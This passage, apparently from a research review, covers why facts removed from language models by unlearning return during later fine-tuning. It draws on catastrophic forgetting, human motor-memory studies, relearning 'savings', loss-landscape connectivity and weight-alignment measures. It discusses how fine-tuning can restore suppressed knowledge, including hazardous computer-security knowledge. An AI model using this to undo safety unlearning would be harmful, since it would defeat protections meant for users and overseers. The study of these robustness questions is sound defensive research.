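This is the quadratic model with a = 0. For the fast direction in the two-weight example at t = 2.6, the exponential leaves 7 per cent of the suppression, and the bound allows up to 28 per cent. More training always reduces the remaining suppression, so in the simplified analysis recovery rises and then levels off, with no drift that could make it fall.

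The paper tests the formula by comparing its predictions with the actual recovery of 1,000 deleted facts in one training run. The correlation between predicted and actual recovery was 0.53, and the rank correlation was 0.21. Scores recovered by an average of 0.003 for the 20% of facts with the lowest predicted recovery and 0.459 for the 20% with the highest. The formula was much worse at predicting the amount of recovery. It predicted an average change of −0.009, a slight further loss, but scores actually recovered by an average of 0.159.

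The formula was still useful for designing an unlearning method. KAU uses it to account in advance for later training. Without that part, excess recovery rose from 0.0111 to 0.0250 at a similar depth of forgetting.

The paper's statement that "recovery grows as the fine-tune proceeds" describes earlier evaluations, not its own tests, which gave mixed results. In one set of 20-epoch runs, excess recovery peaked within the first five epochs for the ZeroFisher method but kept rising until the last epochs for GraphDPO. As with Chen and colleagues' RMU scores, ZeroFisher's peak may only mean that the reference was catching up.

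Another result conflicts with the assumption that training stops at the original weights. On one graph, the GraphDPO model regained about 160 per cent of what unlearning had removed, calculated from the paper's figures, and ranked the deleted facts higher than the original model had. The reference also improved, so the new data probably made some deleted facts easier to infer. Drift can therefore improve the ranking of the target facts. The quadratic model rules this out because it places the optimum for those facts at the original weights.

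### What the quadratic model leaves out

The two losses in the model have the same axes, but real losses need not. Suppose that a = 0, the curvatures are again 1 and 0.05, unlearning moves the weights to 2 and −1, and the target loss is ½(w₁ + w₂)², which depends only on their sum. This loss falls from 0.5 to zero at about t = 0.7, climbs to 0.31 near t = 3.9, and then falls back towards zero. Recovery can therefore fall temporarily even when the two losses share an optimum. This cannot happen if the relearn set's loss is the target loss itself, because gradient descent with small enough steps cannot raise the loss it minimises.

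Curvature also changes during training. The theory of Huang and colleagues needs a similar assumption of stability, and the evidence they cite for it comes from limited runs that trained all the weights of base models. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) studies what can happen without fixed curvature, using a very wide two-layer network that learns from examples whose answers depend on one direction in the input. The first layer quickly aligns with that direction while the second layer hardly moves. Under some conditions, the slow change in the second layer then returns the alignment to zero, even though the data source stays the same. Strong nonlinearity in the data promotes this loss, and larger starting weights in the second layer reduce it. This is ordinary training from random weights, so it shows only that fast learning and slow loss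 can occur without a change of task.

AdamW rescales the gradients, which narrows the gap in speed between fast and slow directions. In the extreme case, where an optimizer moved both weights in the example at the same speed, the suppression would vanish just as the drift finished, and the target loss would never go below 0.25. *When Forgotten Facts Return* leaves this rescaling out of its formula too. Its hypothesis is that a row of weights that receives a gradient in 1 per cent of steps would move 1 per cent as far as a constantly trained row under plain gradient descent, and 10 per cent as far under Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based.

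The learning-rate schedule affects how far a run gets, because t is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. If the rate falls linearly to zero, t reaches only half the value it would have reached if the rate had stayed at its initial value. A run that would have reached t = 5.2 then stops at the peak, t = 2.6, and measuring recovery only at the end would not show that it can fall.

The two-weight example tracks loss, but most experiments count correct answers. Suppose a language model gives the right name whenever the target loss is below 0.1. In the example, it would start at about t = 0.8 and stop at about t = 11.9, long after the loss had begun to rise. If the relearn set's optimum were at a₂ = 0.4 instead of 1, the loss would settle at 0.08 and the model would keep giving the right name. Accuracy can therefore level off while the probability of the correct answer falls.

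## What do studies of forgetting in networks and people say about the fall?

A model whose recovery peaks and then falls forgets the same facts twice, first through unlearning and then through ordinary training on other data. Psychologists have studied the second kind of forgetting, caused by learning something else, for more than a century, and neural network researchers have studied it since the 1980s. Most of their work predates unlearned language models, so it can suggest explanations for the fall but does not measure it.

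### Interference from new learning

People who learn one set of material and then a second remember less of the first. Psychologists call this effect retroactive interference, and Müller and Pilzecker described it in 1900. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) recounts a later experiment by Barnes and Underwood. People learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs declined fairly gradually.

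McCloskey and Cohen found a much more abrupt loss in an artificial network in 1989. They taught it 17 sums that involved adding one, then 17 that involved adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, correct answers to the old sums dropped from 100 to 20 per cent. They fell to 1 per cent after ten rounds and to zero by the fifteenth. This kind of loss is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that deep networks still almost completely lack the human ability to learn new things without losing old ones.

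The scoring made the loss look more complete than it was. French explains that an answer counted as correct only if every output unit was within 0.5 of its target, so one unit outside that range could make a nearly correct answer count as wrong. Tests that require an exact book title are similarly strict.

The book-title experiment by Hu and colleagues resembles the one with "dax" because fine-tuning teaches a new response to an old cue. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues on authors' names, no new response competes with the old one. This may be why it showed no clear fall, though it also differed from the book-title experiment in other ways.

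French argued that catastrophic forgetting comes largely from overlap between a network's internal representations of old and new material. Interference alone would cause only a decline, so a theory of the whole curve must also explain the early rise. Under the shared-change hypothesis, the same overlap causes that rise.

### Retraining on part of an old set

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a small network 100 random associations between strings of ten binary digits. They then trained it on five new associations, which damaged the old ones, and retrained it on only some of the original 100. At first, the associations they left out improved almost as much as those they retrained, even when they retrained only ten.

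They calculated how large the effect should be in a simpler network with no hidden layer. If retraining on m associations begins after random damage to the weights, then at the first small step

improvement in the others ÷ improvement in the retrained ones = mc/(1 + (m − 1)c)

Here c is the average cosine similarity between the updates for two associations, which is 0.25 for random inputs of zeros and ones. The ratio is 0.25 when m is 1, 0.77 when m is 10 and 0.94 when m is 50. Small overlaps add up because all the retrained associations move the weights in a partly shared direction. This may be one reason a relearn set can work even if none of its examples closely resembles a target fact.

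Each connection in Hinton and Plaut's network had two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that shrank by 1 per cent after every update. Retraining changed mainly the fast weights, which cancelled the damage in the slow ones. When the fast weights decayed, the newer associations returned and the old ones faded again. Recovery was therefore temporary by design. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such weights, but Hinton and Plaut noted that their analysis of the early improvement also holds without them.

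They mention no fall, and their published curves cover 20 passes through the retrained associations. But they use a geometric argument to show that the benefit to the other associations shrinks as retraining continues. In a network with two weights and two associations, the weight values that give the right answer for each association form a line, and the original weights lie where the two lines cross. Retraining on the first association moves the weights straight towards its line.

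The same picture allows recovery to peak and then fall. Suppose the lines are 30 degrees apart, and damage has left the weights one unit along the first line and two units above it, on the same side as the second line. During retraining on the first association, the squared distance to the second line falls from 1.52 to zero as the weights cross it, then rises to 0.25. The second association ends up better than it was before retraining but worse than at the crossing, where it was perfect. If starting points are spread evenly around a circle, retraining initially helps the second association from five-sixths of them. From one-third of all the starting points, the weights also cross the second line, and the second association then loses at least some of the gain.

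Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, studied what remains when retraining is complete. They proved that in a linear network, after random damage to the weights, fully relearning some associations reduces the expected error on the others. If the network has n weights and relearns n₂ associations, then with their standard choice of input size and damage,

expected reduction in error per association = n₂/n

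The expected error after the damage is 1, so a network with 100 weights that relearns 50 associations recovers half of what it lost on each association it does not relearn. Some improvement becomes almost certain as the network grows, provided that both sets of associations grow with it. Stone and Jupp contrasted this lasting benefit with the "usually small and transient recovery" in earlier work.

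There is some evidence of this effect in people. In an earlier experiment by Stone and two colleagues, participants learned where the letters were on a scrambled keyboard and then partly forgot. Relearning some positions helped them recover others, though Stone and Jupp acknowledge that not every study finds the effect.

The theorem guarantees only an average improvement at the end, so it allows a higher peak along the way. The result also depends on how the network forgot. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), the same two researchers shrank all the weights towards zero instead of adding random noise, and proved that relearning some associations then makes the others worse on average. Gradient ascent and NPO instead use updates that depend on the forget set, so neither theorem settles what should happen after unlearning.

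Another difficulty is that a network may do well on the associations left out of retraining by inferring them from the others rather than remembering them. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of Unrehearsed Items in Connectionist Models*, separated inference from memory and found recovery without such generalisation in networks with a hidden layer. The amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back towards their original values. Kodama and colleagues later measured the same movement in their networks with readable rules.

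### Training on an unrelated task

The closest early parallel to the whole curve is an experiment in which the later training was unrelated to the old memories. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) taught a network 100 associations, then damaged this knowledge by training the network on five new associations for 400 epochs. They then trained it on another five for 50 epochs and tracked its performance on the original 100. They ran this 380 times with different combinations of new associations.

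After one epoch of task C, performance on task A improved in 63.4 per cent of the runs. The share dropped below half after the fifth epoch. When Harvey and Stone instead damaged the knowledge by adding random noise to the weights, the share was 65.3 per cent after one epoch and stayed above half for all 50 epochs. Unlearning is closer to the first version because it also changes the weights through training.

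Their explanation is geometric. Let r be the distance between the damaged weights and the original ones, and d the distance between the original weights and a solution to task C. In a space with very many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles. If the weights move in a straight line from the damaged point to the solution, then after a fraction q of the journey

(distance from original weights)² ≈ (1 − q)²r² + q²d²

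This distance is smallest at q = r²/(r² + d²) and then increases. If the solution to task C is twice as far from the original weights as the damaged weights are (d = 2r), the minimum comes one-fifth of the way along, where the distance has fallen only slightly, from r to 0.89r. The distance is back to r two-fifths of the way along and reaches 2r at the end.

This is the quadratic model from the previous section with every weight moving at the same speed. Separate fast and slow directions make the peak much higher, but a peak can occur without them. The geometry suggests that almost every run should improve at first, but the effect was weaker in practice. Harvey and Stone attribute the difference to their simplifying assumptions, such as the straight path. They reported how many runs improved but not by how much, so their results do not show how high the peaks were.

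### A fast and a slow memory

Researchers have measured a movement memory in people that returns and then fades. In *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006) asked 14 people to reach for targets while holding a robotic arm that pushed their hands sideways. Over more than a hundred reaches, participants learned to push back. The robot then pushed in the opposite direction for 15 reaches, which cancelled the learned response. Finally, it held each hand on a straight path, so that participants made almost no sideways error, and measured the force they applied.

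At first this force was near zero or in the direction of the more recent training. Over the next 10 to 20 reaches, the original response returned without retraining and then gradually faded.

To explain this, Smith and colleagues proposed two memories that learn from the same error, one fast and one slow:

fast(n+1) = A_f · fast(n) + B_f · e(n)

slow(n+1) = A_s · slow(n) + B_s · e(n)

The force applied on trial n is the sum of the two memories, and the error e(n) is the force needed minus the force applied. B is the learning rate, and A is the share of a memory that remains from one trial to the next. The researchers used one set of values to illustrate the model and later fitted another to the participants' data.

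| Parameter | Illustration | Fitted to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory, share kept (A_f) | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Fast memory, learning rate (B_f) | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Slow memory, share kept (A_s) | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Slow memory, learning rate (B_s) | 0.004 | 0.02 |

The brief training in the opposite direction mainly changes the fast memory. By the end of it, the slow memory still holds the first response and the fast memory cancels it. If their values are s and −s when the error becomes zero, the force n trials later is

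force(n) = s(A_s^n − A_f^n)

With the fitted values and s = 1, the formula gives:

| Trials without error | Slow memory | Fast memory | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.35 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 90 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The fast memory disappears within a few trials and reveals the slow one, which then decays more gradually. A model with two memories may not fully describe people. *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference* reports learning curves that converge less than the model predicts, and suggests that even slower processes may exist.

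A recovery curve could have the same shape if unlearning acted like the brief training in the opposite direction. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* attributes the rebound to that training being too short for the slow component to decay fully. In the TOFU experiments, unlearning did take far fewer steps than the training that had taught the model about the fictional authors. By the same reasoning, recovery should be weaker after longer unlearning, as Hu and colleagues found for book titles.

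But the motor memories decay even without any error to learn from, whereas a weight in a language model stays where it is if its gradient is zero. The exception is weight decay, a small pull towards zero that AdamW usually includes. With a typical decay setting of 0.01 and the learning rate from the book-title experiment, this would shrink a weight by about 0.01 per cent over 60 steps, far too little to explain the fall. The pull would also be towards zero, not towards the weights' values before unlearning.

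The role of error also differs. People recovered the old response while making almost no errors, but an unlearned model recovers facts because it is reducing its loss on the relearn set. The later decline in the motor experiment can be explained without a competing lesson, whereas a competing lesson may have caused the fall in the book-title experiment. Finally, nobody has shown that unlearning is stored in weights that change faster than those that hold the facts.

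### Drops that recover

Research on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, has also found the opposite pattern, called the stability gap. When the training data changes, performance on earlier material often drops sharply and then partly recovers, even without further training on that material.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, observed it for individual facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Zhou taught the model invented facts, then trained it on a stream of about 3,000 others without repeating the first ones. Zhou measured the log-odds of the right answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that answer's share of the probability among eight possible answers, and compared them with the log-odds when the model had never learned the fact.

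The advantage from having learned the fact shrank to about 0.4 between steps 75 and 125, then partly returned. At 0.4, the odds of the right answer are about 1.5 times as high. With fewer checkpoints, the drop had seemed later and much smaller, with a lowest advantage of 1.1 to 1.5 at step 250.

The fall in the book-title experiment could be the first half of a stability gap, and the titles might have returned if training had continued past step 60. This is not the most natural explanation, because a stability gap usually follows a change in the data and nothing changed at step 40. A longer run would show whether the titles return.

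Performance may sometimes drop without much loss of knowledge, which Zheng and colleagues (2025) call "spurious forgetting". According to Zhou's summary, they attribute much of the decline in continual learning to a loss of task alignment, in which the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it correctly to the old task. O'Neill (2026), whom Zhou also cites, tracked invented facts through a series of weight updates and found that the facts were still stored after the model failed to produce them. Both results make it more plausible that a change in answer style could cause recovery to fall.

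Yang, Jones, Mozer and Ren reported in 2024 that language models fine-tuned on documents in a fixed, repeating order forget each document and then begin to recover it before its next turn. They called this anticipatory recovery. If a relearn set repeats in the same order every epoch, the score on related facts might rise and fall with the position in the cycle. Shuffling the data differently in each epoch would show whether a peak depends on the order. Anticipatory recovery is a less likely explanation for target facts that never appear in the cycle, and nobody has tested it on an unlearned model.

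### Model size and the order of learning

Anticipatory recovery became stronger in larger models, but the evidence on forgetting in general is mixed. Ramasesh and colleagues (2022) found that larger pretrained models forgot less. Luo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models with one to seven billion weights on a series of tasks and found that the larger ones forgot more. In 2026, Zhou still described it as unsettled whether larger models forget more or less. The fall in the book-title experiment occurred in a small model, and these results don't show whether it would be larger or smaller in a big one.

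The order in which a network first learned its facts may also matter. French describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which pretraining on random samples from a highly structured domain eliminated later catastrophic interference. The new examples resembled the old ones, so learning them conflicted little with what the network already knew.

French also describes an experiment with rats that learned how long to wait before pressing a lever for food. One group learned to wait 40 seconds, then eight, then 40 again, and learned the 40-second wait no faster the second time. Another group first learned both waits together and could later switch quickly between them. Facts about TOFU's fictional authors resemble what the first group learned, because the model learns them in a separate block after its original training. Facts that a model learned alongside everything else may survive further fine-tuning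 better.

### Faster relearning as a sign of memory

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who pioneered the experimental study of memory in the nineteenth century, detected memories that people could not recall by measuring how much faster they relearned the material. Psychologists call the time saved "savings". Hetherington and Seidenberg later applied the method to neural networks, and French wrote that many networks that seemed to have completely forgotten what they had learned could relearn it very quickly. Later work found that catastrophic forgetting does not always allow such fast relearning.

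Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included all the target facts, and their experiment can serve as a savings test of unlearned models. The RMU model's score rose much faster than the retrained reference's. Zhou also cites Lee and colleagues (2025), who took a model that had a capability and trained it to behave like a model that never had it. The trained model still recovered the capability faster than the other could learn it. Huang and colleagues likewise found traces of earlier training in models whose behaviour they had reversed.

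The difficulty is to show that the savings come from the fact itself. A model may learn "Myrorak's element is zoridium" quickly because it has seen the word "zoridium" before or has practised answering questions about elements. Zhou controlled for this by giving the same starting model three different histories:

- **Learned:** the model trained on the correct fact, that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
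- **Control:** it saw Myrorak and zoridium equally often, but in separate facts. For example, it learned Myrorak's registry code and that Dalooq's element is zoridium.
- **Wrong:** it learned that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

The experiment used 576 such facts. Zhou set aside 192 for the final test and rotated them between histories across runs, so each fact served as its own comparison. After the initial training, every model trained on the same stream of new facts. At step 100, when recall of the learned facts was close to its lowest point, Zhou trained a copy of the model on each target fact and measured its progress with differently worded questions.

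The gain was the rise in the log-odds of the right answer, averaged over measurements after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Savings were then

savings = gain for a learned fact − gain for the same fact in the comparison history

The main comparison used only the Learned and Control histories. Zhou then repeated the experiment with all three histories. The last column shows the updates saved as a share of the number needed to learn a fact the model had never seen.

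| Comparison | Average savings | Share of updates saved |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and Control, main experiment | 0.177 | 18% |
| Learned and Control, repeat | 0.170 | 19% |
| Learned and Wrong | 0.171 | 24% |
| Wrong and Control | −0.002 | −5% |

In the main experiment, savings were positive for all three seeds, and each 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. The last row shows no sign that practice with the question produced the advantage, but it doesn't rule this out, because learning the wrong answer may have slowed the model down and hidden a benefit from practice.

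The effect was small. A new fact took about four updates to reach a probability of 0.9, and earlier learning saved about 0.7 of an update. In one of the three seeds, the interval for the number of updates saved included zero.

The forgetting was also incomplete. At step 100, the learned facts still had higher log-odds than the control facts, and this head start might have explained their faster progress. Zhou adjusted for it in two ways, and the savings remained positive. An attempt to remove the head start entirely by training on wrong answers at a high learning rate reduced the difference to about 0.09 but severely damaged the model.

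Savings stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 from step 50 to step 250, while the difference in log-odds first shrank and then grew again. How much the model seemed to have forgotten therefore poorly predicted how quickly it could relearn. In the two-rate motor model, by contrast, savings come from what remains in the two memories, so they disappear as those memories decay.

Zhou's result comes from one small model, three seeds and facts that the model had recently learned through fine-tuning. The model lost them through ordinary training, with no unlearning, so the experiment is a good match for the second loss in a recovery curve but not for the first.

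### Testing for savings after the peak

The same test could show what happened to the book titles that a model recovered and then lost. Researchers would take a late checkpoint, train it directly on the lost titles and on titles it had never learned, and compare how quickly it learned each set. If it learned the lost titles faster, at least some information about them would still be in the weights, and the fall would be a second suppression. Nobody appears to have run this test on an unlearned model after its recovery peaked. Xu and colleagues use relearning to classify forgetting as reversible or irreversible, but they start from the unlearned model, before any recovery.

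The new titles used for comparison should belong to the same authors as the old ones, and the model should have seen their words equally often in other contexts, because a model may relearn *Le Petit Sultan* quickly if it knows Al-Kuwaiti's name. The relearn set also names one book per author, which competes with that author's other titles. Using the same authors makes this competition equal for old and new titles. Otherwise, it could slow the relearning of the old titles and hide their savings, as may have happened in Zhou's Wrong history.

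The researchers should test every target title, including those that never came back. If they chose only titles that appeared at the peak and later vanished, they would favour ones that were easy to learn or had appeared by luck, and they could not select the new titles in the same way.

It would help to run the test on the unlearned model and at the peak as well as at the late checkpoint. Smaller savings at the late checkpoint than in the unlearned model would suggest that fine-tuning had erased part of what unlearning left behind. Savings at the peak would need careful interpretation, because a fact that already scores high has little room to improve. In Zhou's experiment, savings were −4.89 before the stream of new facts began, when the learned facts were close to their maximum score. Counting the updates needed to reach a fixed probability would avoid this problem.

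Finding no savings would be weaker evidence than finding some. With 192 facts, Zhou's confidence intervals extended about 0.09 to 0.14 on either side of each estimate. With ten facts, they would be more than four times as wide, extending about 0.4 to 0.6 on either side, which is too wide to detect an effect of 0.177. A savings test would therefore also need a forget set of about 200 authors.

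## What does the shape of the loss landscape predict?

Researchers can also look for signs of suppressed knowledge without further training. They measure the distance between the unlearned model's weights and the original's, and test how well models with weights in between the two perform. In image classifiers, these measurements predicted fairly well which models would recover what they had unlearned. In language models, distance predicted recovery weakly, and the performance of the in-between models hardly predicted it.

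### Barriers between models

A loss landscape is the loss considered as a function of the weights. If a model had only two weights, it would look like hilly ground, with the weights giving the position and the loss giving the height. Real models have far too many weights for anyone to draw the whole landscape, but researchers can measure it along a straight line between two models, A and B. They mix the weights,

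w(α) = (1 − α) · w_A + α · w_B

and test the mixed model at several values of α from 0 to 1. A and B are linearly mode connected if the loss does not rise along the way. If it does rise, the height of the rise is called the barrier. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined it for error rates:

barrier = highest error on the line − average error of A and B

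They tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures and ignored barriers of less than 2 percentage points.

This formula works when A and B have about the same loss, a condition that Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, state explicitly. An original model and its unlearned version do not meet it on the target facts. Suppose the loss on those facts is 0.1 in the original and 3.1 in the unlearned model, and rises steadily in between. The formula gives a barrier of 3.1 − 1.6 = 1.5, although there is no hump. A second version, which *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) takes from Entezari and colleagues, compares each mixture with the same mixture of the two losses:

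barrier = max over α of { L(w(α)) − [(1 − α) · L(w_A) + α · L(w_B)] }

In the example this gives zero. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) uses a third version, which counts only a rise above the worse of the two models and also gives zero here.

All three versions record only the worst point on the line, so they miss any improvement along it. Kiss and colleagues mixed pairs of separately trained image classifiers, after reordering the neurons of one to match the other. Accuracy rose slightly near each end of the line before dropping towards the middle. In the widest networks in their main comparison, mixing in 10 per cent of the second model raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. This peak lies between two finished models rather than along a training run, but it is a good reason to publish the whole curve.

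### Chance and forgetting

Frankle and colleagues used barriers to measure how much the result of training depends on chance. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders. When they copied ResNet-20, a small image classifier, at its random starting weights, error between the trained copies rose to the level of guessing. There was no barrier when they copied it after the first 3 per cent of training. The larger ResNet-50 had to be trained for 20 per cent of the run before copying removed the barrier.

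Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, applied the idea to catastrophic forgetting. They trained a network on one image task, then either on a second task alone or on both together, and continued this way with further tasks. The loss on the first task rose along the line from the first model to the models trained on one task at a time, but stayed low along the line to the jointly trained models.

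Distance did not explain the difference. After five tasks, the network trained on one task at a time was closer to the first model than the jointly trained network was, yet it had forgotten more. Mirzadeh and colleagues looked to curvature instead. If d is the change in the weights and H is the matrix of curvatures at the first model, the loss on the old task rises by about

½ dᵀHd

A short move in a steep direction can do more harm than a long move in a flat one. With five epochs of training per task, the harmful change lay mainly in the steepest directions. With 20 epochs, both kinds of training began in flat directions, but training on one task at a time still caused forgetting, so the curvature must have changed during training.

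These results suggest that recovery can fall even when the weights move only a little, and that the loss landscape around the recovered model may not predict the fall.

### Forgotten aeroplanes

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested whether distance and connectivity predict recovery. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier small enough to retrain in about three hours, for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They then made the model unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes, so the suppressed knowledge was the correct label for those pictures.

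The experiment uses pictures of atypical aeroplanes, which a model tends to label correctly only if it has trained on them. Typical pictures would be uninformative, because the reference model, which is retrained without them, still labels almost all of them correctly.

They compared a dozen unlearning methods, including SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions away from the original's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. After unlearning with SCRUB, circuit breaking or random relabelling, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes was around 50 per cent, close to that of the reference model. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100 per cent. The same fine-tuning left the reference model at about 50 per cent, so the other models had not learned the missing labels from the retain set. The result was similar for 500 atypical pictures drawn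 from all ten classes.

Fine-tuning recovered the most suppressed knowledge when it used pictures the model had already trained on. Recovery was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned the SCRUB model on test pictures it had never seen.

For one comparison they extended the fine-tuning to 300 epochs. That is about 116,000 steps if they kept the batch size of 128 from the original training, compared with 60 steps in the book-title experiment. A run this long might show a late fall, but they published only the accuracy before and after it. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures was nearly 100 per cent at the end, so there was no large, lasting fall, though a temporary one could have gone unrecorded.

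The lack of a fall is unsurprising here because the original weights already suited the retain set, which corresponds to the case with no drift in the quadratic model. A 300-epoch run on unfamiliar pictures, with the whole curve published, would be a harder test.

### Distance and connectivity in image classifiers

Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights. The methods that recovered most easily had moved the weights least. The connectivity results were similar. There was no loss barrier between the original model and the SCRUB model, but there were barriers between the original and both the retrained reference and the models from two methods with some resistance to recovery.

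They then designed methods to increase these quantities directly:

- **Weight distortion** adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retain set.
- **Distance regularisation** trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- **Connectivity-based fine-tuning** raises the loss halfway between the original and unlearned models, which creates a barrier.

The first two methods resisted recovery much better than earlier ones. The third created a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights less, and it was less resistant on CIFAR-10. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicted resistance more reliably than the barrier did. The ranking of methods varied somewhat, though. Connectivity-based fine-tuning did well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and distance regularisation lost its resistance in a larger network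 with the same settings.

The next table compares weight distortion with an older method that trains on the retain set with weight decay, which shrinks the weights. It gives percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning on the retain set.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forgotten pictures, before | Forgotten pictures, after | Test pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 10 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 93.4 |
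| Weight decay | 50 | 60.0 | 82.2 | 93.1 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

One epoch of weight distortion produced more resistance than 100 epochs of weight decay, but lowered test accuracy by almost 3 points. The most resistant methods generally had the lowest test accuracy. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences of two or three points in the last two rows may be noise.

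In a further test on larger images, accuracy on the forgotten images fell during fine-tuning, from 84.4 to 73.9 per cent after unlearning with distance regularisation. Test accuracy rose slightly, so general damage was not the cause. The reference's accuracy on the forgotten images also fell, from 67.5 to 63.5 per cent. Training on the retain set can therefore reduce accuracy on forgotten images, but two measurements are too few to show a peak. The unlearning had also been incomplete, since the model started well above the reference. The percentages fit a test of 77 images, which would make the model's drop about eight images.

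The barrier between the original and the reference may exist only because the reference was retrained from scratch, not because it was trained without the forgotten pictures. Frankle and colleagues found barriers between networks trained on the same data from the same random weights, so a second ResNet-18 trained on all the aeroplanes would probably also be separated from the original by a barrier.

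### Language models without barriers

Unlearning starts from an already trained model, so by the same reasoning barriers should be rare. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work that found none between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Chen and colleagues repeated the connectivity test for unlearning on TOFU. They measured the barrier along the line from the original Llama-3.2-1B to each of 46 unlearned versions, and it was exactly zero for 42 of them.

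Those 42 included every model from the dense methods, which change nearly all the weights a little: RMU, NPO and gradient difference (gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set). They also included the models from Chen and colleagues' own pruning method. These were the most resistant in the study, while RMU models were among the least resistant, but both had the same barrier, so it could not be used to rank their resistance. The four exceptions came from selective pruning, an older method that removes whole neurons, and had barriers of 0.076 to 0.387.

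Distance from the original model was little better at predicting recovery. Chen and colleagues took 30 unlearned models of two sizes that had kept reasonable utility and fine-tuned them on the forget and retain sets together. They compared each model's distance from the original with its rise in extraction strength. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. Without the models from their own pruning method, the correlation was −0.10.

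The distance a model's weights move can be a misleading sign of how well it resists recovery. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the open model Qwen2.5-14B, the weights moved 404 units, about as far as with pruning (443). But accuracy on hazardous computer-security questions fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent, so the model had unlearned almost nothing. Fine-tuning then lowered its score by 2.7 points, compared with 1.2 for the pruned model. The noisy model would look about as resistant as the pruned one if judged only by distance and change in score, though it had hardly anything to recover. Weight distortion worked in the image classifiers because training after the noise left accuracy on the forgotten pictures near the reference's.

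Models along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights may provide useful information that a barrier leaves out. Cheng and Amiri tested such mixtures of language models on MUSE, a benchmark of books and news. The mixtures behaved much like the original for a large part of the way, and strong forgetting appeared only beyond a threshold. The ability to repeat text word for word declined before knowledge of its content. An unlearned model moving back along this line would therefore recover a lot before reaching the original. However, fine-tuning does not have to follow the line, so this result only suggests how recovery might happen.

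Cheng and Amiri also compared unlearned models with retrained ones and found that only NPO models were smoothly connected to them on measures of forgetting. NPO models still recovered substantially in Chen and colleagues' tests, so this connection did not make their forgetting permanent.

The evidence on whether a smoother landscape protects a model is also mixed. Cheng and Amiri averaged several NPO models along a low-loss curve, and the averaged model was more resistant to fine-tuning on Wikipedia text than NPO alone. Xiao and colleagues tested a training method designed to find flatter regions of the landscape, and its benefit varied between settings.

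### Which weights moved

Chen and colleagues argue that resistance depends on which weights unlearning changes. Their measure, the forget-retain alignment gap, needs no fine-tuning. It takes five steps:

1. Run the original model on small samples of the forget set and the retain set. For each input j to a layer, record its average strength on each sample, x_j(forget) and x_j(retain).
2. For each weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, calculate its importance to the forget set relative to the retain set: F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(forget) / x_j(retain).
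3. Calculate the reverse: R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(retain) / x_j(forget).
4. Square the change that unlearning made to each weight: D_ij = (unlearned weight − original weight)².
5. Compare the pattern of changes with the two patterns of importance, using cosine similarity over all the layers together:

alignment gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

(The full formulas add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

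For example, suppose two weights each have size 1. The first has an input of strength 2 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second has an input of strength 1 on the forget set and 2 on the retain set. Then F = (2, 0.5) and R = (0.5, 2). If unlearning changes only the first weight, the cosines with F and R are 0.97 and 0.24, so the gap is 0.73. If it changes both weights equally, the two cosines are the same and the gap is zero. Making the changes ten times larger wouldn't alter either result, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on size.

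This might predict recovery because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the strength of its input. If an input is zero throughout the retain set, fine-tuning on that set cannot restore the weights attached to it. The argument is weaker when the relearn set includes the target facts, which activate those inputs again. It is also weaker for inputs that are small but not zero, because AdamW scales up small gradients.

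Recovery is the rise in extraction strength. Even when the relearn set included the target facts, the gap had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery across the 30 models. The correlation was −0.74 without Chen and colleagues' own method. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B after unlearning a tenth of TOFU.

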